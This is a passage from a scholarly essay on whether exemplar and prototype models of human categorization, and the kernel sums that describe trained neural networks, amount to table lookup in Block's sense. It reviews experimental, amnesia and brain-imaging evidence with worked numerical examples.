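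The exact-fit solution shows that complicated processing isn't enough. Calculating K⁻¹ for thousands of exemplars takes far more work than following the branches of Block's tree, yet the resulting machine may just reproduce arbitrary labels. If Block's criterion measured only the amount of calculation, this machine would score higher than a regularized one that had learned something about the categories. A sensible version of the criterion has to include what the processing does with the stored items as well as the amount of processing.

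Exemplar models with a moderate sensitivity and restrained weights have a better case for being more than lookup. Adding an exemplar to one of these models changes its answers for everything nearby, while adding a conversation to Block's list leaves the machine's other conversations unchanged. Nobody supplied the model's answer for the item at 2.8, whereas one of Block's programmers supplied each pun. In ALCOVE, experience also determines which dimensions matter and how much each exemplar counts.

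A defender of the lookup inference can reply that "density estimation" and "Bayesian inference" describe what the sum achieves, whereas Block was judging how a machine works. This is a good objection to the strong form of the precedent. Shi and colleagues present the mechanism's simplicity as an advantage because it makes Bayesian inference psychologically plausible, but their result doesn't show that exemplar retrieval has the richness Block thought intelligence required.

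But this objection doesn't rescue the weak form of the lookup inference, which says only that such a system retrieves what it has stored. A process can do more than retrieve and still fall well short of a mind. A pollster who interviews a thousand voters and estimates how millions will vote isn't looking up the result, even if the arithmetic is simple, because the estimate isn't in any of the interviews.

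No precise point separates lookup from estimation. When c is 1, the nearest of the three exemplars to the item at 2.8 supplies 49 per cent of the total similarity. Its share rises to 74 per cent when c is 3 and 98 per cent when c is 10. As c increases, the answer depends more on that exemplar and less on how the exemplars are distributed. Two machines with the same equation can therefore differ greatly in how much they resemble a lookup table, and one has to examine a particular machine's kernel and weights to tell how much it does.

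## Do people categorize by similarity to remembered instances?

The precedent holds only if exemplar theory is at least partly true of people. The woman in the park may compare the animal with an average dog or apply a rule, rather than compare it with dogs she remembers. Asking her won't show which method she uses, because people can use a memory without noticing. Psychologists have instead looked for categories where the theories predict different answers, and for people, such as amnesic patients, who should find one method harder than another.

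### Patterns of dots

Medin and Schaffer set out to explain results that came largely from experiments by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, published in 1968 and 1970. People who had studied only distorted versions of a dot pattern, made by moving its dots, classified the original surprisingly well. Psychologists call this the prototype effect.

As with the nine cards, an exemplar model reproduces this effect because the unseen prototype is close to many stored items. Nine dots have 18 coordinates, so two random distortions usually push a pattern in roughly perpendicular directions. If each distorted pattern is 1 unit from the prototype, any two of them are about 1.41 units apart, by Pythagoras's theorem. If someone has studied ten of them and the sensitivity c is 2, a studied pattern has a total similarity of 1.53 to the ten, because it matches itself perfectly and the other nine slightly.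 The prototype's total is 1.35, and an unstudied distortion's is 0.59.

Good performance on prototypes is therefore no evidence that people store them. How steeply performance declines around the prototype may be more informative. In the example, moving half a unit away from the prototype reduces total similarity to the ten studied patterns by only about a fifth, because the new pattern is still almost as close to them as the prototype was. In a model that compares patterns with the prototype itself, similarity falls by nearly two-thirds over the same distance. *Journey to the Center of the Category* argues that people's answers often show the steep decline, and that exemplar models account poorly for such results.

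This argument depends partly on how a model turns similarity into an answer. A decision rule that exaggerates small differences would also make an exemplar model's decline steeper, and psychologists have argued at length about whether exemplar models should have such a rule.

### Exceptions to a family resemblance

Smith and Minda, who defended prototype theory, objected that much of the evidence for exemplar theory came from small, poorly structured categories. In the nine-card structure, two cards from the same category match on 48 per cent of their features on average, compared with 41 per cent for two cards from different categories. When the members of a category have so little in common, people may memorize them because no other strategy works.

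Smith and Minda preferred categories of seven items with a stronger family resemblance. A recent version uses nonsense words. The prototype might be *gafuzi* for category A and *livamo* for category B. Category A contains *gafuzi*, five words that differ from it by one letter, such as *gifuzi*, and an exception, *livazo*, which is one letter away from *livamo*. Category B has the same structure, with an exception that is one letter away from *gafuzi*.

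Exceptions are useful because a prototype model can't get them right without getting other words wrong. It puts *livazo* in category B unless more than half its attention goes to the fifth letter, in which case it misclassifies the category A word that differs from *gafuzi* in that letter. An exemplar model can get *livazo* right because it has stored that word, but only if its sensitivity is high enough for the one perfect match to outweigh the many similar words in B.

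In one experiment by Smith, Minda and a colleague, 16 people learned categories with this structure. The GCM fitted eight of them better than a prototype model did. The other eight, whom the prototype model fitted better, classified the prototypes almost perfectly but did badly on the exceptions. In 1998 Smith and Minda argued that people rely on prototypes early in learning and store exemplars later.

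The standard GCM can't produce the pattern those eight people showed, but it can if its choice rule raises each category's total similarity to a power γ before dividing. If A's total is twice B's and γ is 3, the odds of answering A are 8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. A person with a high γ nearly always chooses the category with the larger total. The table gives the model's probability of a correct answer, with equal attention to all six letters.

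| Score for a mismatch | *gafuzi*, γ = 1 | *livazo*, γ = 1 | *gafuzi*, γ = 3 | *livazo*, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

When γ is 1, the model does very well on the prototype only at high sensitivity, where it also does well on the exception. When γ is 3 and mismatches score 0.5, it gets the prototype right 99 per cent of the time and the exception only 27 per cent, much like the people who seemed to use prototypes. Learning then looks like a rise in sensitivity. As people get better at telling the words apart, their results match rows higher in the table, and they start to get *livazo* right.

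Exemplar theorists refitted the 16 people's answers with γ free to vary. The exemplar model now fitted ten people better, the prototype model fitted five better, and the two tied on one. But the exemplar model had one more adjustable parameter, so its better fit is weaker evidence in its favor. In 2002 Nosofsky and Safa Zaki again showed that exemplars alone could produce the apparent early use of prototypes.

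Smith and Minda had already objected in 1998 that γ "can be a prototype in exemplar clothing", meaning the extra number only lets the exemplar model imitate a simpler theory. The exemplar theorists answered that people differ in how decisively they respond, regardless of what they have stored in memory, and that the exemplar model alone also accounted for the people whom the prototype model fitted badly. Both points seem reasonable. The experiment shows that the early mistakes can be explained without prototypes, though some people may still have used them.

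In the most recent exchange, in 2024, Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang used the same structure to teach people 14 nonsense words over 616 trials. In one condition, every word came up equally often. In the other, the researchers introduced the words gradually, and each appeared often at first and then more and more rarely. The exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew with time in the first condition and shrank in the second. Devraj and colleagues concluded that people discard old exemplars when they are unlikely to need them, and then rely more on prototypes.

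*Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* (Hutchinson, Little and Osth, 2026) explains both results by ordinary forgetting. In its model, each exemplar has a memory strength of j^(−β), where j is the number of trials since the person last saw it and β is the rate of forgetting. With β at 0.7, an exemplar has a strength of 1 after one trial, 0.20 after ten and 0.04 after a hundred. People therefore forget *livazo* as it becomes rarer and start to misclassify it. A prototype model misclassifies it anyway, so its fit improves relative to the exemplar model's, even though nobody has switched to a prototype.

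To check this, Hutchinson and colleagues simulated people who used only exemplars and forgot them at the same rate in both conditions. When they fitted the standard models to these simulated answers, they found the same apparent shift towards prototypes. An exemplar model with forgetting fitted the real answers better than the plain exemplar and prototype models in both conditions. A mixture of prototypes and exemplars fitted no better than the forgetting model, despite having more adjustable parameters. Hutchinson and colleagues preferred the forgetting model because it was simpler, but acknowledged that the data couldn't rule out the mixture.

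### People who can't remember the instances

If people categorize by retrieving remembered instances, those with poor memory should categorize worse. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested this in 1993 with amnesic patients. They showed the patients, and a comparison group with normal memory, 40 heavily distorted versions of a dot pattern. Participants only had to point to the middle dot and didn't know that the patterns belonged to a category. Knowlton and Squire then told them about the category and asked which of a long series of test patterns also belonged to it. For a separate recognition test, participants saw five random patterns eight times each and later had to tell them from five new ones.

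The patients did significantly worse at recognition but not at categorization, where they were right 59.9 per cent of the time. In a later study, a profoundly amnesic man known as E.P. scored 61.1 per cent at categorization, about as well as people with normal memory, although he recognized old patterns no better than chance. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people have one memory system for individual items, which amnesia damages, and another for categories, which may store prototypes.

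In *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* (1998), Nosofsky and Zaki explained the 1993 results with a single store of exemplars. They assumed that amnesic patients store the same patterns but can't tell them apart as sharply, which they modelled by lowering c. This harms recognition more than categorization, because recognition depends on finer distinctions. Someone who can't tell yesterday's terrier from another terrier can still tell terriers from cats. Nosofsky and Zaki also tested people with normal memory after a delay, which should blur their memories in much the same way. Their results closely matched those of the patients. After a week, students categorized 57 per cent of the patterns correctly.

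*Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory* further supports this explanation. The thesis simulated amnesia with a model, based on Hintzman's MINERVA 2, that stored each item less accurately. It also tested people with normal memory who had only a short time to study each item. Both methods reproduced the difference between categorization and recognition.

E.P. is harder to explain. If c is so low that he can't recognize anything, he should have trouble categorizing too, because every pattern will seem about equally similar to the ones he studied. Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, suggested that he didn't need to remember the studied patterns. About half of the test patterns were versions of the same prototype, and the rest were random. Anyone who noticed during the test that many patterns looked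 alike could guess that those were the members of the category.

To test the idea, Palmeri and Flanery showed no dot patterns to a group of students with normal memory. The students identified briefly flashed words, and the researchers then told them, falsely, that dot patterns had also appeared on the screen, too quickly for them to notice. The students then took the same tests as the amnesic patients. *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* reports that their recognition was at chance, as one would expect, but that they categorized 60.4 per cent of the patterns correctly, almost exactly as many as the patients. They accepted 70.9 per cent of the prototypes as members, 61.3 per cent of the slightly distorted patterns, 51.4 per cent of the heavily distorted ones and 36.6 per cent of the random ones.

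Flanery herself took the test ten times, with new patterns each time and no training, and got 81.3 per cent right. She had the advantage of knowing how the computer generated the patterns, but her score shows how much information the test itself provides.

These results largely remove E.P. as a counterexample to exemplar theory, but they don't show that he used exemplars. People could learn the category during the test by, for example, averaging the patterns, comparing each pattern with the last few, or noticing a cluster of dots in one corner.

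However, the test can't explain every result with memory-impaired patients. Bozoki, Grossman and Smith gave people with mild Alzheimer's disease a similar task with drawings of artificial animals, and included an untrained group. The patients who had seen the training animals did better than the untrained ones, so they had learned from the training, and about as much as healthy people of their age. This supports a separate system for categories, at least when the items have features that people can easily describe. It doesn't rule out the single-store explanation, since blurred memories could also support nearly normal categorization.

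*Memory Processes in Classification Learning* (1994) found that amnesic patients classified dot patterns as well as other people did, but were severely impaired at learning to tell apart the paintings of three Italian Renaissance artists. People with normal memory recognized the paintings very accurately but the dot patterns only moderately well. Memory for particular paintings may therefore help people learn an artist's style, as exemplar theory suggests. But amnesia could also have made it harder for the patients to keep track of a rule they were trying out.

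### Rules that look like exemplars

Nosofsky, with Palmeri and McKinley, proposed one of exemplar theory's main rivals in 1994. In their model, RULEX, people look for a simple rule and then memorize the exceptions. In the nine-card structure, someone might learn that a card with a 1 as its first feature is an A, except for 1100, and that any other card is a B, except for 0111. Even for the exceptions, they only need to remember enough features to identify them.

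This model and the GCM fit the average answers to each card about equally well, so Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley looked at how each of 227 people classified the seven cards they hadn't studied. Of the 128 possible sets of seven answers, the two most common were exactly those that a rule about the first feature and a rule about the third would produce. They accounted for 14.1 and 13.2 per cent of the participants. The standard GCM predicted this very poorly.

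Exemplar theorists later pointed out that the standard GCM had assumed everyone paid attention to the same features. They tried a version with five groups of people, four of which gave about 95 per cent of their attention to a single feature. This version predicted that each of the two common sets of answers would occur 13.0 per cent of the time, and it accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in how often the sets occurred. ALCOVE did nearly as well by learning its own attention weights from the cards, which came in a different random order for each simulated person.

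The repair works because an exemplar model that gives almost all its weight to the first feature behaves much like a rule about that feature. One could take this as a success for exemplar theory or as a sign that the two theories no longer differ much in such cases. Someone who ignores three of a card's four features is hardly making an overall comparison, as the woman does when she compares the animal to her aunt's dog.

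COVIS, a theory Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998, holds that people learn categories through two systems that compete to produce each answer. One tests rules that people can put into words, while the other gradually learns boundaries that are hard to describe because they combine several dimensions. In one of their experiments, items varied on two dimensions, and the best boundary between the categories was a line with a slope of 0.60. All five participants behaved as if they used a flatter line, which suggested that their answers were biased towards a simple rule about one dimension.

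Attention could again explain the result, because the GCM also predicts a flatter boundary if participants gave more weight to the more informative of the two dimensions. This shift would have helped them very little, though. In one simulation, the best attention weights raised accuracy only from 68.3 to 69.7 per cent. But ALCOVE, which learns from its errors, still shifted its attention in the right direction.

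Erickson and Kruschke found what looked like stronger evidence for rules. They taught people to sort rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. A simple rule about one dimension separated two large categories, and each of two exceptions had its own category. The researchers then tested two new rectangles that were equally far from the rule's boundary, one closer to an exception than the other. An exemplar model should put the closer rectangle in that exception's category more often. People put the closer rectangle in that category 11 per cent of the time and the other rectangle 10 per cent of the time. A model called ATRIUM, which combines a rule with exemplars, fitted the whole set of answers much better than the GCM.

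But Erickson and Kruschke had printed numbers beside the rectangles to show their exact values on each dimension. When exemplar theorists repeated the experiment without the numbers, the 96 people who learned the categories put the rectangle closer to the exception in the exception's category 34 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the other rectangle. The GCM accounted for 97.3 per cent of the variance in people's answers with three adjustable parameters, and ATRIUM accounted for 98.5 per cent with eight.

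The exemplar theorists thought that the printed numbers had become part of what people remembered about each rectangle. A simpler explanation is that people used a rule such as "above 5", which the numbers made easy to state. An earlier experiment by Nosofsky and his colleagues showed that people can categorize by rules. When participants were told which rules to use, the exemplar model failed dramatically while rule models did well. The exemplar model did better when participants learned the same categories in whatever way they liked. Its failure in the first case also answers the suspicion that an exemplar model with enough adjustable parameters can fit anything.

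### Photographs and rocks

All these experiments used simple artificial items, partly because using a model requires knowing where each item lies in people's psychological space. It is easy to describe a rectangle by its height and the position of a line, but much harder to find dimensions that describe every photograph of a dog.

In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used computer vision to get around this problem. They collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people about 10,000 small, blurry photographs of airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each person classified 200 pictures, and each picture received about 50 judgments. People agreed about most of the pictures but disagreed about some, especially those of cats and dogs.

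The researchers described the pictures in five ways, including by their raw pixels and by the activity in the last layer of a trained neural network. Psychological models used each description to predict how people would divide their answers. An exemplar model compared a picture with all 1,000 pictures in each category. Prototype models compared it only with each category's average, but two of them could learn how much weight to give each dimension.

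Those two prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model with all five descriptions. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer about 2 percentage points more often than the exemplar model did. The choice of description mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both kinds of model did well with descriptions from networks trained to classify pictures and poorly with raw pixels.

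One reason may be the number of dimensions. In simulations with complicated categories and few dimensions, Battleday and colleagues found that the advantage of exemplar models over prototype models grew with the number of training examples. With many dimensions, the two did equally well, because there are many more ways to separate the categories with a simple boundary. Describing photographs well enough takes roughly 64 to 1,024 dimensions. Exemplar models may therefore have succeeded so often in the laboratory partly because the experiments used simple shapes with few dimensions, such as rectangles and semicircles.

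The study doesn't show that people recognize dogs by comparing them with an average dog. Nobody knows which dogs the participants had seen before, so the pictures in the data set had to stand in for their memories. The trained networks had also learned to arrange pictures so that simple boundaries separate the categories, which favours prototype models, although the result also held when the models used pixels instead. The most flexible prototype model learned separate weights for each of the ten categories, while the exemplar model used one set for all of them, because giving it the same freedom would have taken too much computing.

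Nosofsky and his colleagues have instead used photographs of rocks. Geology students learn from examples to tell types of rock apart, much as participants do in the laboratory, but the rocks vary in many natural ways. Battleday and colleagues note that rocks are a narrower set than animals and vehicles and can be described with fewer dimensions. Exemplar models have accounted for how people classify the rocks.

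In the rock studies, researchers ask people how similar photographs of rocks look, use the ratings to place the photographs in psychological space, and then train a neural network to predict the positions of other photographs. This probably comes closer to how people see the rocks than a network's own description does, but it takes a lot of work. A hundred photographs make 4,950 pairs to rate, and 10,000 would make about 50 million. Nobody has shown that a network trained on a small set of rocks would also place more varied pictures correctly. The studies suggest that exemplar models can work on more than artificial shapes, but not that they would do better than prototype models on everything people see.

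### How much the precedent needs

The evidence for exemplar theories is strongest when people learn perceptual categories from individual examples, practice a lot, and have to handle exceptions or irregular boundaries. Prototype theories explain early learning and the categorization of familiar objects about as well as exemplar theories do. Explicit rules explain some categorization when a rule is easy to state or someone provides one. The evidence doesn't show what share of human categorization relies on exemplars.

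People may also differ in the strategy they use. *Linking Subclinical Autistic Traits and Perceptual Category Learning* (2025) fitted prototype, exemplar and mixed models to each participant separately, and added a guessing model for anyone who showed no particular strategy. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026) counted a strategy as a participant's dominant one only if its model did better than the alternative and better than it did on shuffled versions of the person's answers. Both treat prototypes and exemplars as strategies that may vary from person to person. The disputes over γ and forgetting are a reason for caution about such labels, because people who use only exemplars can produce answers that a prototype model fits well.

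The precedent doesn't depend on exemplar theory explaining all categorization, since one real human case is enough for a counterexample. People who learn to classify all the nonsense words correctly, including *livazo*, are a good candidate because a prototype can't account for their success. But they might have learned a rule and memorized the exception, in which case their answer for *livazo* would be more like an entry in a lookup table than a weighted sum.

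If it turned out that people used only prototypes, the precedent would fail as stated, since its first premise is about remembered instances. But this would be little comfort to someone who thinks that comparing things by similarity is too simple to be cognition. A prototype model also uses a kernel. If p_A and p_B are the prototypes of the two categories, it predicts

P(A | x) = K(x, p_A) / (K(x, p_A) + K(x, p_B))

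In the prototype models that Battleday and colleagues used, K is a Gaussian kernel. A prototype model makes one comparison per category, while an exemplar model might make a thousand, so the prototype model's processing is even more elementary in Block's sense. If people recognize dogs this way, a very simple comparison is central to human thinking.

With the linear kernel, comparing an item with the average of a category gives the same result as comparing it with every member and averaging the results. Suppose two dogs have the measurements (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a new animal has (1, 1). Its kernel values with the two dogs are 3 and 7, which average 5. The average dog is (2, 3), and the new animal's kernel value with it is also 5. An equation that sums over examples can therefore correctly describe a system that stores only their average.

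## Stored instances or learned weights

Other linear learners have the same ambiguity, even when they give their examples different weights. Take the earlier model with the Labrador (3, 1) and the cat (1, 2). One machine stores both animals, with weights of 0.1 and −0.1. A second machine keeps only the weights that training produced, 0.2 for muzzle length and −0.1 for whisker length. Both give the new animal (2, 1) its earlier score of 0.3, and they agree about every possible animal (x₁, x₂), because

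0.1(3x₁ + x₂) − 0.1(x₁ + 2x₂) = 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂

The left side of the equation sums over examples and the right side sums over features. Because the two sides are equal, the two machines classify every animal the same way, so we can't tell from their answers which one has stored the Labrador.

The second machine can't recover its examples, because a Labrador (4, 1) and a cat (2, 2) would have left it with the same two weights. This matters if we later learn that both original animals bite and want to predict whether the new one will. The first machine can change both its weights to 0.1 and get a score of 1.1. The second machine can't calculate this score, because its weights fit the Labrador and cat equally well, and that pair would give 1.5. People can sometimes answer such questions, as Brooks's participants did when they learned only afterwards that the names of their symbols divided into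 Old World and New World. This doesn't prove that they stored the examples, because a network with separate weights for each name could have identified which names a new symbol suggested.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou made a general argument of this kind in a 1990 chapter on the indistinguishability of exemplar memory and abstraction. Besides an average, an abstraction can record which features occur together. If it records enough of these combinations, it can support the same answers as a store of instances. For example, the context model would give the same answers from a count of how often each of the 16 possible cards had appeared as from a separate memory of every occasion. Experiments can still rule out a particular abstraction, such as a prototype that misclassifies *livazo*. But if people's answers fit the exemplar formula, it doesn't follow that they store instances one by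 one.

### An exemplar model made of synapses

Two weights cannot reproduce the GCM, but a large set of weights can. Ashby and Rosedahl showed how such weights might exist in the brain. In their model, each cell in the sensory cortex responds most strongly to one stimulus, and its response to other stimuli falls with their distance from that one, just as similarity does in the GCM. Every sensory cell has a synapse, or connection, onto each of two cells in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. One striatal cell favours the answer "A" and the other "B".

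Suppose again that category A has items at 1 and 2, category B has an item at 4, and c is 1. When the item at 1 appears, the cortical cell for 2.8 responds at 0.165. If the person correctly answers "A", the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens that cell's synapse onto the "A" cell in proportion to its response. The item at 2 adds 0.449 to the same synapse, and the item at 4 adds 0.301 to the synapse onto the "B" cell. If an item at 2.8 then appears for the first time, the cell for 2.8 is the most active, and its synapses onto the "A" and "B" cells already have strengths of about 0.61 and 0.30, which are the GCM's total similarities for the two categories. The model takes their logarithms, adds random noise and gives the answer with the stronger signal. With the right kind of noise, it chooses A with a probability of 0.67, exactly as the GCM does.

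The model therefore doesn't compare the new item with remembered ones. It made the comparisons during training, when each item also changed the synapses for similar stimuli. The final step resembles a table lookup, since the model finds the cell for the stimulus and reads off two numbers. But this table also has entries for stimuli that never appeared in training, because learning generalized to them. Someone who shares Block's view would have to decide whether that learning is part of the processing or only its history.

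A stored exemplar is hard to find in this model. Ashby and Rosedahl suggest that it might be the strength of a synapse, or the spine on the striatal cell where the synapse sits. They add that stimulating the spine would produce an urge to answer "A" or "B" rather than bring back a memory. Even equating an exemplar with a synapse or spine may go too far, because the item at 2 changed the synapses of every cell that responded to it, and each synapse combines the effects of many items. No single part of the model corresponds to that item, whereas ALCOVE has a separate unit for each exemplar. Ashby and Rosedahl doubt that the striatum could work as ALCOVE does. Between 50,000 and 350,000 cortical cells connect to each of its main cells, so it probably has too few cells to give one to every exemplar.

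The exact match with the GCM depends on some unrealistic assumptions, such as that people learn nothing from their mistakes. Ashby and Rosedahl dropped four of these assumptions and simulated Nosofsky's semicircle experiments. The more realistic model's predictions still agreed closely with the exact version's (r² from 0.955 to 0.999). When they refitted the GCM to the realistic model's answers, it accounted for at least 98.1 per cent of the variance. They concluded that comparing how well the two theories fit people's answers is probably fruitless.

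They argue that other evidence favours the neural version. Damage to the striatum, as in Parkinson's disease, impairs category learning, but most studies of amnesic patients have found it intact. In one difficult task with hundreds of trials, an amnesic patient had no explicit memory of the first day when he or she returned for the second, but started that day performing slightly better than a participant without amnesia. When researchers assigned items to categories at random, so that people apparently had to memorize them, brain scans showed activity in the striatum but typically not in the hippocampus, which is important for remembering particular events.

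When people have to combine several dimensions to learn a category, delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds almost completely prevents learning. With simple rules, even a 10-second delay makes no difference. The neural model attributes this to the short time within which dopamine can strengthen a recently active synapse. The model also learns responses rather than category labels, which explains why swapping the response buttons disrupts performance when people have to combine dimensions.

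The amnesia results are the weakest part of this case, because Nosofsky and Zaki could explain some of them with blurred exemplars. The effects of delayed feedback and swapped buttons are harder to explain by retrieval alone. Ashby also helped develop COVIS, and the new model is a simplified version of its slower, nonverbal system. He and Rosedahl don't claim that it explains how people use explicit rules.

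The neural version makes the precedent's second premise a little less secure, because a critic might say that an urge to press the left button is a habit, and that habits aren't thinking. But calling the urge a habit doesn't show that it is lookup, since it extends sensibly to things the person has never seen.

### Races between memories

Exemplar theorists can reply that the brain might have used synapses in this way but instead retrieves instances. Response times are one source of evidence, because retrieval takes time. In 1997 Nosofsky and Palmeri proposed a model that follows each decision step by step. Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese tested it further in *Effects of similarity and practice on speeded classification response times and accuracies* (1999). In the model, when an item appears, all the exemplars race to be retrieved, and those more similar to the item tend to be faster. The winner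 moves a counter one step towards its own category. The race repeats until the counter reaches a limit and the person answers.

In the nine-card example, where every mismatch scores 0.3, each step for card 1010 has a 0.85 probability of going towards A, compared with 0.71 for 1110. If people answer when one category is three steps ahead, they need about 4.3 steps on average for 1010 and 6.2 for 1110, which fits Medin and Schaffer's finding that people were faster on 1010. This limit also suggests an interpretation of γ, the disputed exponent in the GCM's choice rule. If the limit is k steps and there is no background noise, the odds of answering A are the ratio of the two total similarities raised to the power k. On this reading, people with a high γ are cautious and collect more evidence before they answer.

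The model predicts that practice makes people faster for two reasons. First, as in Logan's theory of skill, the more memories a person has stored, the sooner one of them tends to be retrieved. Second, these memories come to outnumber the random associations that dominate at the start of training, so the counter reverses direction less often.

Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese tested this with 12 shades of red that varied in brightness and saturation. Students sorted them into two categories over 384 trials, as quickly as they could without making mistakes. The model fitted the response times and accuracies for individual colours well, including how they changed with practice. The main analysis included only 76 of the 177 students, because many of the others had performed poorly.

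The model assumes that people retrieve individual exemplars, but its success doesn't prove that they do. It also assumes that each exemplar's retrieval time follows an exponential distribution. Under that assumption, a race among nine exemplars has the same odds and timing as a race between two signals, one for each category, if each signal's speed equals the item's total similarity to the exemplars in that category. The synapses in Ashby and Rosedahl's model store exactly those totals. Their published model doesn't describe how a single decision unfolds over time, but a version that did could produce the same response times without storing any individual memories.

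### Exemplars and prototypes in brain scans

Brain activity might distinguish theories that make the same predictions about behaviour. In *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, Mack, Preston and Love (2013) taught 20 people the 5-4 structure, then scanned their brains while they classified all 16 possible objects. Exemplar and prototype models fitted people's answers about equally well, and only one participant's answers clearly favoured either model.

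The researchers therefore compared the models on an internal quantity, the total similarity between an object and everything the model has stored. With equal attention and mismatches worth 0.3, both models classify 1110 and 1111 as As. But the exemplar model's total is higher for 1110 (2.21) than for 1111 (1.51), while the prototype model's total is about three times as high for 1111 as for 1110. Mack and colleagues trained a program to estimate these totals from patterns of brain activity. The patterns matched the exemplar model better in 13 participants, the prototype model better in one, and both equally well in the other six. In simulations, the method correctly identified which model had produced the activity.

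This is good evidence against a simple prototype account of the task. It is weaker evidence that people retrieved individual objects, because in Ashby and Rosedahl's model the total similarity is also the combined strength of an item's synapses. Mack and colleagues' view has some further support from parts of the occipital, parietal and frontal cortex, where the activity patterns for different objects resembled each other as the exemplar model predicted once it included attention. The parietal areas are also involved in retrieving memories. But cells that had learned to respond to the most informative features could show similar patterns without storing separate instances. Mack and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to one task, and that they scanned people only after the main learning was over.

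Bowman and Zeithamova (2018), in *Abstract Memory Representations in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex and Hippocampus*, reached a different result. The prototype model fitted the behaviour of 73 per cent of their participants reliably better than the exemplar model did, as reported in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020). Activity in the front of the hippocampus and a lower part of the prefrontal cortex followed similarity to the prototypes. Signs of exemplar representations appeared only under a lenient statistical threshold.

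The 2020 study was designed to encourage both ways of categorizing. Participants learned two species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons, with eight features, each with two possible values. Every studied animal shared six features with the prototype of its species. Among the 29 people analyzed, prototype signals appeared in the same two regions during learning, along with exemplar signals in lateral parietal and inferior frontal areas. People also classified the studied animals more accurately (83 per cent) than new ones equally far from the prototype (77 per cent). In the final test, this advantage was no longer reliable and only the prototype signals remained.

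The category structures may explain much of the disagreement. As Smith and Minda had objected, the 5-4 structure encourages people to memorize individual objects, whereas the cartoon animals clustered around their prototypes. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (Blank and Bayer, 2022) used dot patterns and found prototype signals in parietal areas and exemplar signals in the hippocampus, roughly the reverse of the 2020 result. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, which studied autistic adolescents, also found prototype signals in parietal areas. So it is too early to treat activity in any one region as a sign of exemplars or prototypes.

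Prototype signals don't prove that people store prototypes either. Bowman and colleagues mention that a prototype might emerge as a by-product of retrieving exemplars, much as Hintzman's echo does. The scans suggest that brain activity can track similarity to prototypes and to exemplars, sometimes in the same task, but they don't show whether the brain stores instances as separate records.

### The path kernel and the GCM's kernel

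The same uncertainty affects Domingos's formula for trained networks. His original theorem was an idealization, but *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derived an exact version for classification networks and computed it for realistic ones to machine precision. The sum is still hard to interpret, and it differs from the GCM's in several ways.

In the GCM, an exemplar's memory strength is the same whichever item the person is classifying, whereas an example's coefficient in Domingos's formula depends on the query. Suppose a network is trained in two stages of equal length, with the following errors and tangent kernels.

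| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the Labrador | −1 | −0.2 |
| Kernel between the Labrador and animal P | 1 | 3 |
| Kernel between the Labrador and animal Q | 3 | 1 |

The path kernel is 4 for both animals. But the Labrador adds 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 to P's score and 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 to Q's, because Q was closer to the Labrador when the network's error was large. To write each contribution as a coefficient times the path kernel, we need 0.4 for P and 0.8 for Q.

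*The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) points out that the theorem gets its familiar form by multiplying and dividing by the path kernel, at the cost of making the coefficients depend on the query. On its own, this form tells us very little. If the coefficients can change with every query, we can write any score f(x) as a sum over n examples, using any kernel that is never zero, by setting

aᵢ(x) = f(x) / (n K(x, xᵢ))

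Even a rule such as "it barks, so it is a dog" could take this form. Domingos's theorem is more specific, because it relates each contribution to the network's errors at each moment of training. Domingos also notes that one can make all the coefficients equal by including the errors in the kernel. But then an example's "similarity" to a new animal partly depends on how wrong the network was about that example, which is not what psychologists mean by the word. The GCM is easier to refute because its memory strengths are fixed, as when the context model couldn't explain people's judgements about a rare category.

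The tangent kernel also changes during training. This is a smaller difference, since people's similarity judgments change too. Someone learning to tell dogs from wolves may come to ignore size, and in ALCOVE the new attention weights apply to every exemplar, including those stored before the change. But the path kernel's total still includes the early comparisons. Further training can correct their effects, but it doesn't redo the comparisons.

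ALCOVE itself learns by gradient descent, so Domingos's theorem should apply to it if the steps are small enough. Its output then has two descriptions as a sum over examples. One uses the similarities to the exemplars it stores, and the other uses the path kernel. If its attention weights stay fixed, the path kernel between items x and y is proportional to

Σⱼ s(x, aⱼ) s(y, aⱼ)

where the sum is over the stored exemplars aⱼ. Two items therefore get a high value if they resemble the same exemplars. Both descriptions can be correct, but only the first corresponds to ALCOVE's separate exemplar units.

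This kernel also doesn't guarantee that an item is most similar to itself. With exemplars at 1, 2 and 4 and c at 1, the item at 2.8 has a sum of 0.32 with itself but 0.55 with the item at 2. The same happens in the linear example, where the path kernel is proportional to the linear kernel. The new animal (2, 1) scores 5 with itself and 7 with the Labrador. In the GCM, every item has a similarity of 1 to itself and less to anything else. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* says that this property makes the Gaussian kernel easy to interpret, because the closest examples are responsible for the output.

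Part of the problem is only scale. If we divide each value by the square root of the product of the two items' values with themselves, every item scores 1 with itself, and the 0.55 becomes 0.91. But path kernels can also be negative, which reverses an example's influence, while an extremely dissimilar exemplar in the GCM has almost no influence. "Similarity" is therefore a looser description of the path kernel, which weakens the precedent somewhat. This is also a problem for the lookup inference, because a lookup should depend most on the entry that matches the query.

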